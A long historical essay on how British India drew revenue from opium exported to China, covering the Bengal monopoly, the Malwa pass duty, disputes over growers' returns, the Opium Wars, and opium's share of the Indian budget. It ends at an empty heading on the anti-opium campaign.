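# Opium revenue in British India and the slow end of the opium trade with China

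## How opium became a source of government income, 1773–1860

For more than a century the British rulers of India drew public revenue from opium, most of which went to China. In the Ganges plain the British bought the crop, processed it and auctioned it. In western and central India, where Indian princes ruled, the British charged private traders a fee on each chest they exported. For most of the nineteenth century only the land tax brought in more. China banned the drug until the end of the 1850s, Britain fought two wars there that kept the market open, and members of Parliament attacked the trade from the 1840s onward. But exports to China stopped only under agreements that Britain and China made in 1907 and 1911.

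### The drug and the government

Opium is the dried juice of the poppy *Papaver somniferum*. Growers cut shallow slits in the unripe seed pod and scrape off the milky juice after it oozes out and thickens. The juice contains morphine, which dulls pain and causes dependence. Arab traders brought the plant to India around the eighth century. Indians mostly ate the drug. Richards (2002), in *Opium and the British Indian Empire*, describes them swallowing it as small pills or drinking it in water; in some districts people also smoked it, mixed with leaves. The Chinese began smoking opium in pipes during the eighteenth century, and by the 1820s the habit had reached nearly every level of society. The Qing dynasty, which governed China until 1912, had forbidden the opium trade since 1729.

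At first, the East India Company, a London trading corporation with a royal charter, ruled the Ganges opium country. It won control of Bengal by war in 1757, and in 1765 it obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring Bihar. A Governor-General in Calcutta headed the Company's Indian administration, and a Court of Directors in London supervised him. After the Indian revolt of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown in 1858.

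The Governor-General, now also called the Viceroy, and his council formed the Government of India, which raised its own taxes and kept its own budget. It reported to the India Office, the London department of the Secretary of State for India, a minister who answered to Parliament. Parliament could question him, press for inquiries and pass resolutions on Indian policy, but it did not pay for Indian administration. This mattered a good deal in the later argument over opium, because a vote in London to give up the revenue would create a shortfall in Calcutta's budget but not in Britain's. The opium system passed from Company to Crown with hardly any change.

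### The Bengal monopoly

Before the Company controlled opium, a ring of merchants in Patna, the chief city of Bihar, lent money to growers ahead of the season and bought the crop at a price the ring had fixed. The Company's men at Patna took over the business after 1757, and in 1773 Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, claimed the monopoly for the Company itself. He leased production to private contractors. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Bengal Opium*, an essay by the historian Nic Allen, this led to adulterated opium and coerced cultivators, and in 1797 the Company replaced the contractors with its own salaried officials. Two Opium Agents now ran the business, one for Bihar, with a factory at Patna, and one for the Benares country further up the Ganges, with a factory at Ghazipur. A regulation of 1799 prohibited anyone from growing poppy for any buyer but the Company.

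The system rested on a yearly contract with a very large number of smallholders. Pinch (1987), in *Opium and the Peasant in North India*, reconstructs the calendar for Bihar. In September or October a grower undertook to sow a plot of agreed size, usually through a *khatadar*, a local man who kept the opium accounts for one or more villages. The grower then received a cash advance of up to five rupees per bigha, a bigha being about five-eighths of an acre. A second advance of up to four rupees followed in January or February if the crop looked promising. Neither carried interest. (Around Benares growers got a single advance, in September.)

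In February the grower's family picked the poppy petals, which the Agency also bought. They then slit the pods one by one and scraped off the juice. From the start of April growers carried the juice to weighing stations, where officials examined it and paid the fixed price minus the advances. The final adjustment to the payment came between August and October, after the Patna factory had tested the opium. Because the Agency set the price beforehand, growers earned nothing extra from a good year at the Calcutta sales, and they could not lawfully sell to anyone else.

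At its height, the operation was very large. According to Allen, the two agencies had about 1.34 million licensed cultivators on some 562,000 acres in 1879–80, or roughly four-tenths of an acre each. The Historical Association puts the supervising staff at about 2,500 clerks in a hundred offices.

Each agency sent its crop to its own factory. Workers tested the raw opium for purity in an examining hall and blended it so that every batch had the same strength. This mattered commercially because buyers prized Bengal opium for its reliable quality and could get cheaper opium elsewhere. Workers then moulded the opium into cakes the size of a melon, each inside a shell of pressed poppy petals. The cakes dried for several weeks before workers packed them, forty to a chest, with crushed stalks and leaves as padding. A chest of Bengal opium held about 160 pounds.

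The chests then went to Calcutta, where brokers auctioned them. An 1857 article in *Household Words*, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited, described the sales (reproduced by Dickens Journals Online). The auctions had grown from two a year to twelve. The bidders were English, American and other merchants who could take the drug wherever they liked, though everyone understood that most of it would go to China.

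The Company deliberately ended its part in the business at the auction. It could truthfully say that it carried no opium to China, although it manufactured the drug and sold it to people who did. *The Global Career of Indian Opium and Local Destinies*, a study of the trade from western India, traces this arrangement to the Chinese ban. The Company preferred to keep opium off its own ships and let private traders run the risk of smuggling, because it had a large lawful trade at Canton to lose. The British bought great quantities of tea there, and Chinese merchants wanted silver for it and very few British goods. Smugglers sold opium for silver on the Chinese coast, and the silver bought tea. By 1839, according to the Historical Association, opium sales paid for the entire British tea trade.

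### Malwa opium and the pass duty

The Company could forbid private poppy growing only on land it governed. A second great opium district lay on and around the Malwa plateau, in western and central India. It was divided among princely states, which kept their own rulers but came under British supremacy after the Company defeated the Maratha powers in 1818. Gwalior was the largest supplier. Private traders advanced money to the growers, bought the juice, had it packed and sent it to the coast, and the princes taxed the crop. From the 1770s, merchants from the Portuguese settlements on the west coast shipped Malwa opium to Macau, the Portuguese port near Canton. It sold for about half the price of Bengal opium and competed for the same Chinese smokers.

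From 1803 the Company tried to block these exports. Traders moved their business to Daman, a Portuguese port near Bombay, whose officials let the opium through and charged duty on it. After 1818 the Company instead tried to buy the whole Malwa crop and auction it at Bombay, as it auctioned Bengal opium at Calcutta. The auctions began in 1821 and went badly. The Company's purchasing agent did not know the market and bought whatever he could find. When word spread that the British would take any amount, growers planted more than ever before, and the surplus went to smugglers.

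The Company then made agreements with the princes, who were to limit cultivation and seize unlicensed opium in return for a share of the profit, but the promised profit did not materialize. The ruler of Kotah alone lost 60,000 rupees as the trade died down, and merchants and growers lost too. Critics within the Company increasingly argued that the policy was endangering the political settlement of central India. Meanwhile, by one estimate, as much as two-thirds of Malwa exports in the 1820s left through Daman.

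Smugglers took a long detour to avoid British territory, carrying opium from northern Malwa to Pali in Rajasthan, across the desert to Karachi in Sindh, and then by sea back down the coast to Daman. *The Political Economy of Opium Smuggling in Early Nineteenth Century India (2009)* notes that Sindh was one of the last independent states in the subcontinent. The Company had no customs posts there. *Smuggling India*, a study of illicit exports from the region between 1818 and 1870, argues that much of this traffic continued older trade relations that were now labelled criminal, and that it succeeded because the colonial administration was weak. That fits the history of the Bombay auctions, which failed even though the Company had just become the strongest military power in western India.

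In 1830 the Company gave up trying to own Malwa opium and began to tax it. A trader could now buy a pass from the British agent at Indore, pay a fixed sum per chest, and send the opium openly through Bombay. A Malwa chest, at about 133 pounds, was smaller than a Bengal one. The Company could not charge more for the pass than the detour through Sindh cost without driving traders to that route.

Officials soon reached that limit. Tytler's *Circular N. 4142 of the Territorial Department Revenue*, an order the Bombay government sent out in 1854, enclosed earlier minutes with the results of the pass system. For the first five years the duty was 175 rupees a chest and brought in about 390,000 rupees a year. The Company then cut it to 125 rupees. Over the next eight seasons traders paid it on an average of 15,412 chests a year, and annual revenue averaged about 1.8 million rupees, more than four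 times as much. The lower fee does not explain the whole increase, because exports to China were also booming in the later 1830s, but it gave traders a clear reason to choose Bombay over a desert crossing.

The detour through Sindh closed after British troops occupied Karachi in 1839 and Britain annexed Sindh in 1843. *The Global Career of Indian Opium* cites a reinterpretation of the conquest that finds some correlation between opium policy and the decision to annex. Whatever the motive, officials saw the fiscal consequence at once. Another part of the same minutes, in the Qatar Digital Library, records that in April 1845 the Bombay government was asked whether the price of a pass could be raised, since the route through Sindh was shut and prices in China were high. The duty had already risen to 200 rupees in 1843, and it then rose to 300 and, in June 1847, to 400. In the 1847–48 season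 the government collected about 4.4 million rupees on only 11,128 chests, fewer than the average at the old rate.

The British agent in Malwa thought the increases in the price of a pass hurt nobody in India. He wrote that the price worked "neither on the producer nor the speculator, but on the consumer in China." He had an interest in thinking so, but the export figures up to that point supported his view.

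The Company did not go back to controlling the crop. In 1846 the Court of Directors warned against enlisting the princes to stop opium that travelled without a pass. It also pointed to the evil effects of the earlier restrictive system, in a passage preserved by the Qatar Digital Library. A duty was easier because it required no factory, advances or contracts with growers, and it left the trader to bear any loss on the crop.

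### The margin on one chest

In 1857 *Household Words* published what it called the commercial history of a pound of opium. The Company paid the grower about ninepence for the juice, spent about three shillings more on it, and sold the opium at Calcutta for an average of twelve shillings. The magazine rounded the total cost to four shillings. The table scales these sums up to a 160-pound chest and converts them at two shillings to the rupee, roughly the rate that the magazine's figures for the Malwa duty imply.

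| | Per pound | Per chest | In rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the grower | 9d | £6 | 60 |
| Manufacture and other costs | 3s 3d | £26 | 260 |
| Total cost | 4s | £32 | 320 |
| Auction price | 12s | £96 | 960 |
| Margin to the state | 8s | £64 | 640 |

Two-thirds of the sale price was thus surplus. This surplus varied with the auction price, since costs were fairly stable. The Company had sold opium for as little as seven shillings a pound and as much as twenty-one. If costs stayed at four shillings a pound, the margin on a chest would have been £24 at the lower price and £136 at the higher.

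The magazine warned that its figures showed how the price rose and were not the actual prices of any one year. The split between grower and factory looks especially doubtful. Pinch reports that by the 1860s the Agency was paying about five rupees a seer (slightly over two pounds), or nearly five shillings a pound, more than six times the magazine's ninepence. The Agency had raised its price in the meantime, but hardly by that much. A good part of the "further expenditure" in the magazine's account may well have gone to growers. At the 1860s price, the raw juice for one chest would have cost close to 390 rupees before drying and packing, which would have reduced the margin unless the auction price also rose.

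A Malwa chest brought in less than a Bengal chest but cost almost nothing to tax. According to the magazine's article on Dickens Journals Online, the duty for a pass was 400 rupees, or £40, a chest, which the government collected without buying any opium. The two systems together yielded, in the magazine's words, "no less than five millions sterling" a year, from fifty or sixty thousand chests. That total must be gross receipts. If 40,000 Bengal chests sold at £96 and 20,000 Malwa chests paid £40, receipts would come to about £4.6 million, and the state would keep about £3.4 million after the costs in the table. The amount left after the costs of buying, making and administering the drug is the net opium revenue, which is the better measure of what the government stood to lose.

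### Whether poppy paid the growers

The state set the purchase price on which its margin depended, and historians disagree sharply about how that price affected growers. Rolf Bauer, an economic and social historian at the University of Vienna, studied archival records of growers' costs and receipts. In *The Peasant Production of Opium in Nineteenth-Century India* (2019), he concludes that peasants grew poppy at a substantial loss and under coercion. In his accounting, as summarised in the BBC's *How Britain's opium trade impoverished Indians*, rent, manure, irrigation and hired labour together cost more than the government paid for the raw opium.

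On this view, growers kept planting poppy because they could not easily stop. The advance was interest-free and came to villages where other credit was hard to get, but it bound the grower to a contract and a delivery target. Local staff earned a commission on every seer of opium from the area they covered. Landowners made landless tenants plant poppy, and Bauer found cases of peasants who refused and then faced arrest, kidnapping or threats to destroy their other crops.

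Older studies, which draw mainly on Richards's *The Indian Empire and Peasant Production of Opium in the Nineteenth Century* (1981), present poppy as a decent bargain for growers. Richards argued that a known price and a certain buyer gave smallholders security, and that the best sign they found the crop worthwhile was the number who sought licences year after year. Pinch tried to calculate the gain. An average family in south Bihar in the 1860s, with four-tenths of an acre under poppy, delivered opium worth about 22 rupees. Pinch subtracted ten rupees for the advances and five for rent, and reported a profit of five.

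The sum is wrong because it should give seven, and it should not include the advances, which the family had already received. By Pinch's figures, the family took in 22 rupees, paid five in rent and had 17 left, plus small amounts for petals, stalks and seed. Those 17 rupees had to cover several months of very laborious work, a great deal of water and heavy manuring, which Pinch leaves out because the household supplied them itself.

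That omission explains much of the disagreement. Pinch writes about the Koeris, a caste of expert market gardeners, in what he calls arguably the most productive opium region in India. A Koeri family with its own well and cattle and many members to do the work could end the season with cash, while a tenant on poorer land who hired labourers and bought manure could easily end it in debt. Bauer's accounts include those expenses. Both findings can therefore be true for different households, but Bauer's claim covers the whole industry and is based on much fuller accounts than Pinch's single worked example.

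Nearly everyone in both camps agrees that the advances kept growers planting poppy. An Opium Agent at Patna wrote that people grew it "more for the sake of our advances than for the profits." Another official there reported in 1860 an almost universal understanding that growers would hand the advances to their landlords as rent, and said that the Agency timed the payments for rent days. Pinch reads this as relief from a burden. Binay Chaudhuri, the historian whose research Pinch draws on and disputes, saw village moneylenders, who often served as *khatadars*, passing state money straight to the landlord and tightening their hold on the grower. Robb, in *Peasants' Choices*, also stresses advance payments and local intermediaries, and finds the same features in indigo and sugar. If growers needed the advance to keep their land, their returning every year for a licence is weak evidence that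 the crop was profitable.

Allen defends the system against the charge of coercion. The regulation that set up the agencies let anyone decline to grow poppy and forbade the agents and their officers to compel anyone. *Household Words* made the same claim in 1857, writing that nobody had to grow poppy against his own interest (Dickens Journals Online). But the rule applied to opium officials, not to landlords with power over their tenants, and the British are unlikely to have written it if compulsion had been unknown.

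Allen's better evidence is what growers did. When opium prices were poor in the late 1850s, many switched to indigo, cotton and sugarcane. In Ghazipur district, the poppy area nearly halved between 1879 and 1900 after the railway made other crops easier to sell. So some growers could leave poppy, at least where they had a good alternative. Their leaving is also what one would expect if poppy paid badly.

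The fixed price was certainly lower than what other buyers would pay. In Rangpore, a district of north Bengal where growers largely ignored the monopoly, illicit opium in the 1820s earned a profit of 200 to 300 per cent, against about 10 per cent under a Company licence. Part of that gap compensated for the risk of getting caught, although that risk was small there. The rest is a fair indication of how much the Company gained from being the only legal buyer.

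### Two wars and a legal market

All of this income came from customers in China, where the government had outlawed opium. For decades the ban did little to reduce the Company's income, because Chinese officials failed to enforce it. Then, in 1834, the Company lost its exclusive right to British trade with China, and many private firms moved in, led by Jardine Matheson. Combined exports of Bengal and Malwa opium rose from 21,885 chests in 1834–35 to 40,200 in 1838–39, according to figures that *The Global Career of Indian Opium* takes from the historian Michael Greenberg. Silver was now leaving China to pay for the drug.

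Some of the Daoguang emperor's advisers wanted to legalise opium and tax it. He sided with those who wanted to suppress it, and in 1839 his commissioner, Lin Zexu, arrived in Canton. Lin arrested Chinese dealers, confined the foreign merchants to their quarters until they surrendered their stocks, and destroyed about 1,000 tons of opium. The government in India felt the effect within the year, as exports of Malwa opium fell to 2,151 chests in the 1839–40 season, about a seventh of the usual number.

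Britain sent ships and troops, beginning the First Opium War (1839–42). Richards states without qualification that the trade had become so valuable that the threat to close it led the British government to attack. The merchants' demand for compensation and British complaints about trade restrictions also played a part, and were easier to defend in public. *The Global Career of Indian Opium* adds a supply-side cause. Once the Company had failed to keep Malwa opium out of China, Bengal and Malwa could both prosper only if the Chinese market grew a great deal, and Chinese enforcement hindered that growth.

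Under the Treaty of Nanking of 1842, China ceded Hong Kong, opened more ports to British trade and paid for the opium that Lin had destroyed. The Qing government refused to legalise the drug, and the trade continued as smuggling. Britain now had a colony on the Chinese coast, and the recent war had shown Chinese officials what might happen if they tried to stop the trade.

The Second Opium War began in 1856, after Chinese officials at Canton seized the *Arrow*, a small trading ship whose British registration had expired. The two sides also disputed opium, access to the interior, and the Qing court's refusal to receive more foreign ambassadors. British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, and the settlement legalized opium imports and allowed China to charge duty on them. The merchants who bid at Calcutta and bought passes at Indore no longer had to smuggle their opium, and the Qing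 treasury began to collect revenue from the drug after more than a century of prohibition.

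## How much of the budget opium supplied, and why it was hard to replace, 1792–1895

Opium earned the government about £5 million a year when the Crown took over India in 1858, according to Banerjea's *A History of Indian Taxation* (1930). Sales kept growing, and by the 1880s traders were shipping more than 90,000 chests from Calcutta and Bombay in an average year, enough, Richards estimates, for 13 to 14 million daily smokers. The government received 93.5 million rupees a year from the trade, or about 16 per cent of its revenue.

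### The size of the share

Some writers think this dependence has been exaggerated and cite much lower figures. Jungkow's *Opium in India* disputes the claim that British India was a "narco-state" and puts opium at less than 9 per cent of revenue between 1792 and 1856, and less than 12 per cent between 1857 and 1920. Deming's *The Economic Importance of Indian Opium and Trade with China* (2011) reports an average of 15 per cent for 1842–80.

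Opium supplied roughly 18 per cent of the government's income in 1857–58, the Company's last full year. *Indian Finance in the Days of the Company* (Banerjea, 1928) reports that excise duties on drink and drugs yielded £843,995 that year, a little over 3 per cent of the government's income. This implies a total income of just under £28 million, of which opium receipts were £5 million.

These figures do not form a continuous series, so the table keeps gross receipts and net revenue apart.

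| Period | Gross, per year | Net, per year | Share of total revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–1856 | – | – | under 9% (long average) | Jungkow |
| 1842–80 | – | – | 15% (long average) | Deming |
| 1857–58 | about £5m | about £3.4m | 18% gross, 12% net | Banerjea; net sum estimated from 1857 prices |
| 1880s | 93.5m rupees | – | 16% gross | Richards |
| 1891 | – | at most £3.5m | about 9% net | Joseph Pease, in Richards |
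| 1857–1920 | – | – | under 12% (long average) | Jungkow |

Much of the disagreement is about which years to count. Jungkow takes his first average from F. Hendriks's 1858 paper in the *Journal of the Statistical Society of London*. He takes the second from tables in *The Opium Industry in British India* (2002), another article by Richards, so the 12 per cent and 16 per cent figures are both based on Richards's work.

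The period 1792–1856 begins long before the pass duty existed, when China bought little opium. If opium supplied 15 per cent of revenue from 1842 to 1856, as Deming's average suggests, it can have supplied only about 7 per cent in the fifty years before that. The period 1857–1920 includes seven years after exports to China had stopped. Dixon (1922), in *The Truth About Indian Opium*, a pamphlet for the India Office, gives export sales of under £2.5 million in 1918–19, or 2 per cent of that year's total revenue of £123 million. Jungkow's averages are fair evidence against the claim that opium financed British rule throughout, but they are of little use for judging how much revenue a finance minister stood to lose in 1880.

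Deming's average is uncertain too. Deming calls 1842–80 a fifty-year period, though it is less than forty years, and repeats Richards's warning that the underlying data may be wrong by 10 to 20 per cent. With a 20 per cent error, a reported share of 15 per cent could be anything from 12 to 18 per cent.

The rupee was a silver coin, and from the 1870s silver lost much of its value against gold, on which the pound was based. At two shillings to the rupee, the rate of the 1850s, 93.5 million rupees was worth £9.35 million. At fifteen rupees to the pound, which is Dixon's rate and close to the market rate of the early 1890s, it was worth only £6.2 million. Sterling totals across the century therefore show a fall that does not appear in the Government of India's own rupee accounts.

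The largest difference is between gross and net revenue. Richards's sum works out at about 1,040 rupees per chest exported, which is too high to be profit and must be gross receipts. Sir Joseph Pease, a member of Parliament, was president of the Society for the Suppression of the Opium Trade, the main group campaigning against the trade. He told the House of Commons in 1891 that the official figures overstated the revenue, and that the net amount was probably no more than £3.5 million. At fifteen rupees to the pound, that is about 52 million rupees, or some 9 per cent of the total revenue implied by Richards's percentage.

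Pease had good reason to choose a low number, but he was right to use net revenue, because that was what the government stood to lose. His comparison slightly understates opium's share, since the total still includes the cost of collecting the other taxes. Even 9 per cent was a lot of money, and the government had few other ways to find it.

### What made the income attractive

James Wilson, the first Finance Member of the Viceroy's council (in effect India's finance minister), thought the opium revenue was almost unique in the history of finance. According to Banerjea, Wilson held that the government asked no sacrifice of its own people, gave many of them a profitable crop, and collected a large income from the people of another country.

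Government officials disagreed about whether Indians really paid nothing. In 1880 the majority of an official Finance Commission held that the opium revenue was "in no proper sense raised by taxation." H. E. Sullivan, a dissenting member, argued that without the monopoly, merchants would compete for a crop that grew in only a few districts and would have to pay growers more for it. Growers and traders would then receive a considerable part of the £9 million that opium brought in at the time. To show that Indians paid no tax on opium, he wrote, officials would have to show that growers received as much as they would in a free market.

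Nobody could show that, since growers who sold illegally earned far more. Sullivan conceded that foreign consumers supplied much of the profit. The burden probably fell on both Indian growers and foreign consumers, but the growers bore their share through a low price for poppy juice rather than a direct tax.

Collection cost very little. Deming cites calculations by the historian J. Y. Wong of what the government spent in 1858–59 to collect each kind of revenue:

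| Source of revenue | Collection cost as a share of gross receipts |
|---|---|
| Salt | 11.83% |
| Land | 10.52% |
| Customs | 4.9% |
| Stamp duties | 3.91% |
| Opium | 1.84% |

The opium figure cannot include the price of the crop or the cost of the factories, so it covers only administration. The comparison is fair for Malwa opium, because the government bought none of it. Over ten years, the cost of collecting the pass duty never exceeded 0.6 per cent of receipts, less than a tenth of the cost of collecting the salt tax at Bombay.

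The income also came from very little land. Jungkow points out that poppy occupied about 500,000 of the roughly 53 million acres that farmers cropped in Bengal in 1900. He offers this as proof that opium was insignificant, and the figure supports him on Indian farming as a whole. For the treasury, however, it means that officials could draw a tenth or more of their revenue while dealing with under one per cent of the cropped land.

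Opium revenue also had a political advantage. British India had many of the conditions that usually allow a state to tax heavily, such as a dense population and taxable trade, yet its revenue stayed very small for the size of its economy. Betteridge (2021), in *Rethinking the Bengal connection*, argues that this was partly a choice. Broad taxes require officials to learn much about people's incomes and property, and people who pay them tend to ask for a say in government. To limit that demand, the British relied on commodities such as opium and on charges for services. Betteridge considers this reliance a real drawback because the state never built up the ability to raise revenue in other ways.

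Indian politicians had little reason to attack a revenue that their own supporters did not pay. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, passed its first resolution against opium only in 1924, according to a book review in The Wire. Most of its early leaders were uneasy about the trade but put India's finances first. Richards quotes the *Hindu*, a Madras newspaper, which wrote in 1895, "Opium may be a great evil, but national bankruptcy is a greater evil."

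### An unreliable price

The government's income depended on what smokers in China would pay, and that changed a great deal. The Victorian Web reproduces early figures for the quantity and value of opium reaching China, which work out to about 1,140 silver dollars a chest in 1816, 1,760 in 1820 and 790 in 1825. The rise in quantity, from 3,210 chests in 1816 to 27,111 in 1836, made up for much of the later fall in price. But between 1833–34 and 1834–35 the number of chests fell by 5 per cent and their value by 16 per cent.

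The Company caused some of these swings itself. It flooded the market in 1831–32, according to The Victorian Web. By the next season China was taking two-thirds more chests, and the price had dropped from about 810 dollars to 650.

Net revenue rose and fell more sharply than the price of opium because the government's costs hardly changed. In 1857 a chest cost the government £32 and sold for £96, so a 10 per cent fall in price would have reduced the margin by 15 per cent.

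Smaller price changes also mattered. Banerjea gives an average auction price of £89 a chest in 1856–57, £7 below the average in the 1857 magazine account. On 40,000 chests, that difference comes to £280,000, a third of what the government collected from drink and drugs in 1857–58.

Political decisions in China could do even more damage to opium revenue. Malwa exports collapsed during Commissioner Lin's campaign of 1839–40. At 125 rupees a pass, this would have reduced duty receipts from a usual 1.8 million rupees to about 270,000. The Government of India lost most of one branch of its opium income within months because of a decision in Beijing that it could not control.

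Officials knew that depending on opium revenue was risky. A parliamentary committee of 1832–33 thought it highly imprudent to treat the monopoly as a permanent source of revenue, and expected an export duty to replace it before long. In 1847 the Board of Control, the London ministry that supervised the Company, suggested either adding a fixed duty to the cost of manufacture or selling at fixed prices. The government would then no longer depend on speculators bidding against each other and, the Board wrote, would avoid "any notoriety being given to the extent of the traffic." Neither plan replaced the Calcutta auctions.

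India's first two Finance Members disagreed about how serious the risk was. Wilson considered the revenue precarious at best. He wanted to supply as much opium as the Chinese would buy and accept a moderate price, so that rival producers would have less reason to enter the market. His successor, Samuel Laing, saw no special danger. He believed people called the revenue precarious because they disliked it on moral grounds, and he compared opium to the drink that British chancellors relied on for half their income.

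Betteridge finds that the government's attempts to manage the market between 1862 and 1908 steadied prices, but officials lacked the information and methods of analysis to get the most revenue. Laing was right for about a generation, but Wilson had the better argument in the longer run because growers in China took a growing share of the market.

### What could have replaced it

Giving up opium in 1857–58 would have left about £3.4 million in net revenue to replace. Land was by far the largest tax. Subtracting opium, customs, excise and Bengal salt from total revenue of £28 million leaves at most £18.6 million for land and everything else.

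| Source | Yield | Growth needed to replace £3.4m |
|---|---|---|
| Land | under £18.6m | at least 18% more |
| Customs, 1857–58 | £2.15m | to 2.6 times its yield |
| Salt in Bengal, 1854–55 | £1.4m | to 3.4 times its yield |
| Excise on drink and drugs, 1857–58 | £0.84m | to 5 times its yield |

An 18 per cent rise in the land tax, which looks like the easiest replacement for opium revenue, could not have fallen evenly. The British had fixed the tax permanently in Bengal, Bihar, and parts of Madras and the Agra province, and could not raise it there without breaking a promise to the landlords. If they kept that promise, the whole increase would have fallen on the remaining districts, whose farmers already paid more than any other group in India.

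The revolt of 1857 made any such increase more frightening. Richards describes a government badly shaken by the revolt and afraid that sudden change would bring more unrest, though he leaves open whether that fear was reasonable or paranoid. The fear was still present in 1893, when Sir James Lyall, a retired governor of the Punjab, recorded a senior colleague's opinion that antipathy to British rule was growing dangerously, partly because of "our over governing and innovating procedures." Officials who thought this way wanted to avoid innovations such as new taxes.

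Salt was the one thing nearly everybody bought, so a salt tax reached even the poorest. The Bengal yield, from *A History of Indian Taxation*, includes the cost of the salt as well as a duty of 2.5 rupees a maund (about 82 lb), so the tax alone would have had to grow by even more than the table suggests.

In the 1920s the Taxation Enquiry Committee calculated that a salt duty of 1.25 rupees a maund cost the average Indian three annas a year (an anna was a sixteenth of a rupee). On that basis, replacing the net opium revenue of 1891, at Pease's low estimate, would have meant raising the duty by about 1.4 rupees a maund, if people bought as much salt as before. This figure uses the population of 1922, and the increase would have been larger with the smaller population of 1891.

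An increase of nearly that size took place in 1923, when the Viceroy doubled the salt duty from 1.25 rupees to 2.5 against the will of the Legislative Assembly. Several members resigned in protest, newspapers and public meetings attacked the decision, and opponents petitioned the House of Commons. The next year the Viceroy let the Assembly bring the duty back down. In 1891 India did not yet have the elected politicians and mass national movement it had by 1923, so the same tax might have met less organised resistance, but it would still have taken more from the poor than opium did.

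An income tax would have spared them, and Wilson introduced one in 1860, but few Indians earned enough to pay it. In 1862 Laing proposed to exempt everyone with an income between 200 and 500 rupees a year. Sir Richard Temple, a later Finance Member, said in 1868 that India offered "not nearly so large a margin to work upon as in England." Those who could pay were largely landlords, merchants and professional men, whose support the British wanted to keep. Collectors also had to know what each person earned, which made the income tax the clearest case of the kind of tax Betteridge describes.

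The obstacle to higher customs duties was British manufacturers, who wanted to sell in India without paying duty. Banerjea complains that free trade was imposed on India for purposes other than its own. In the 1880s the government abolished even the import duties that it levied purely for revenue. It gave up the most obvious substitute for opium when opium receipts were near their height, and it could hardly have afforded to do so without that income.

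The Company had earlier abolished internal customs, one province after another, from 1836 to 1844, because they did so much harm to trade. Banerjea writes that in Bengal they had covered 235 articles, and some goods passed ten customs houses on their way to market. Officers searched travellers and took bribes. The duties had brought in about three million rupees a year in Madras alone, but nobody who remembered them wanted them back. Excise on drink was also a poor substitute for a government trying to answer a moral complaint, because critics already accused it of spreading drunkenness for revenue.

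The remaining option was to spend less. Pease told the Commons that the Indian army took far too much of the revenue, and Banerjea, writing forty years later, agreed that military costs absorbed an exceedingly large share. Cutting the army would have put no new burden on taxpayers. But the 1857 revolt had begun among the Company's own Indian soldiers, and a government that had nearly lost northern India was unlikely to pay for a moral reform by shrinking the army that held it.

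Indian poverty was behind all of these difficulties. Sir William Hunter, a senior official and statistician, complained that the British were trying to run a European standard of administration on an Asiatic scale of revenue. "Men must have enough to live upon before they can pay taxes," he said in 1880. None of the substitutes was impossible, and a mixture of a modest import duty, a somewhat higher income tax and some military savings could probably have covered £3.5 million over several years. But each part would have offended a group that could make trouble for the government, which opium smokers in China could not do.

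### Payments to Britain

Opium also helped India pay what it owed in London. India bought more from Britain than it sold there, and its government had to pay interest, dividends on East India Company stock, and other charges. Creditors in London wanted sterling, so rupees from the land tax were of no use to them unless someone could convert the rupees into claims that people outside India would accept.

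Trade with China provided the claims, because opium paid for the tea and silk that British merchants sold at home for sterling. Deming describes the result as a triangle in which Britain owed China, China owed India and India owed Britain. Opium allowed the three debts to offset one another.

Estimates of opium's share of India's exports conflict even more than estimates of its share of revenue. Deming puts the export share at 31.5 per cent for 1842–59 and just under 19 per cent for 1859–80, and calls opium the largest single contributor to India's export surplus. Jungkow states that the share never exceeded 22 per cent from 1811 onward. They cannot both be right about the 1840s and 1850s, unless Jungkow's figure is another long average. Both agree that opium became less important as India found other goods to export.

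Wong, whose work Deming follows, compares the revenue with interest on the Indian debt. Before the Second Opium War, opium brought in only enough to cover that interest. Afterwards it brought in two to three times as much. Opium money went into the general budget and was not set aside for creditors, but the comparison suggests how a lender in London might have regarded a proposal to end the trade.

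The silver rupee's fall against the pound made these payments harder to meet. A sterling bill of £1 million took ten million rupees out of the Indian budget when a pound cost ten rupees, and fifteen million when it cost fifteen. The government therefore needed more rupee revenue to meet the same obligations, while campaigners in Britain were asking it to give up one of its best sources.

Deming uses the balance of payments to explain why the British kept opium expensive and scarce inside India while selling freely to China. Sales in both countries produced revenue, but only sales to China brought in foreign money. The historian Richard Newman believes that the Company limited Indian consumption out of concern for its subjects. Deming replies that such concern would have applied to the Chinese as well. That is a good point about the policy's consistency but a weaker one about motives, since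 officials may have felt responsible for Indians but not for foreigners.

### Who else gained

Private fortunes depended on the trade as well. William Jardine and James Matheson built their firm partly by carrying opium from Bengal to Chinese smugglers on the coast. Indian merchants also profited, particularly from the Malwa trade at Bombay. Queen Victoria made Jamsetjee Jejeebhoy, the best known of them, the first baronet of Bombay. Bankers, agents and shipowners also made money from the trade.

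Like the British, the princes had public revenue at stake. Dixon estimates that the opium-growing states had about 400,000 acres under poppy each year in the late nineteenth century, which yielded about 54,000 chests. Some rulers watched the trade closely. Glen (2018) relates in *What attitudes about opium were driving the Government of India's policies* that Zalim Singh, the regent of Kotah in Rajasthan, ran a network of informers at the beginning of the century that helped him track opium through his territory.

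The princes' interests partly conflicted with those of the British, since the pass duty took money the princes might otherwise have collected. But they stood to lose far more if the British closed Bombay to their opium, and after 1857 the Government of India relied on them as allies. Glen uses such evidence to argue that revenue was never the only motive for opium policy, which also responded to local politics and was often inconsistent. Any minister in London who wanted to end the exports would have had to deal with the princes' losses as well as Calcutta's lost revenue.

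## The campaign against the trade and the government's answers, 1840–1893

In 1843, the year after the Treaty of Nanking, Lord Ashley asked the House of Commons to declare that the opium trade and the Bengal monopoly were destroying friendly relations with China. Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, was an evangelical Tory already known for his campaigns against child labour. Joseph Pease recounted the episode in an 1875 speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. According to Pease, the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, did not dispute Ashley's facts or arguments, but said that treaty talks with China were at a delicate stage and asked the House to leave opium to the government.

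Thirty-two years later the government was still dealing with the matter, and net opium revenue had grown from about £2.2 million a year to more than £6 million. Robert Fowler, a banker and member of Parliament, had argued in an 1870 debate reported in Hansard that the delay had made the problem much worse. He said that if the House had backed Ashley while the revenue was small, India would have had to strengthen its finances before it came to depend on opium. Fowler recalled that campaigners had also hoped the trade would end with the East India Company, but the revenue had nearly doubled under the Crown.

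### The campaigners and their demands

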